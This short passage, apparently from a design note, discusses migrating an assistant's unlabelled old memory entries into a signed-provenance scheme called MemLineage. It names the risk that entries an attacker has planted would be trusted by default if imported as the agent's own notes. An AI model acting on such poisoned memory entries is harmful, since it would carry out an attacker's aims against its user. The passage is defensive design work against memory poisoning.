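A developer who adds labels to an existing assistant must decide what to do with old entries, whose origins nobody recorded. MemLineage drops entries without a valid signature, so the developer must either lose them or sign them during the import. Importing them as the agent's own notes, with no parents, would make them trusted by default, including any that an attacker had already planted. Importing them as external is safer, but the assistant would have to ask about addresses that the user gave it a year ago. The developer can spread out these questions by having the assistant ask about an old entry only when a sensitive call first depends on it.
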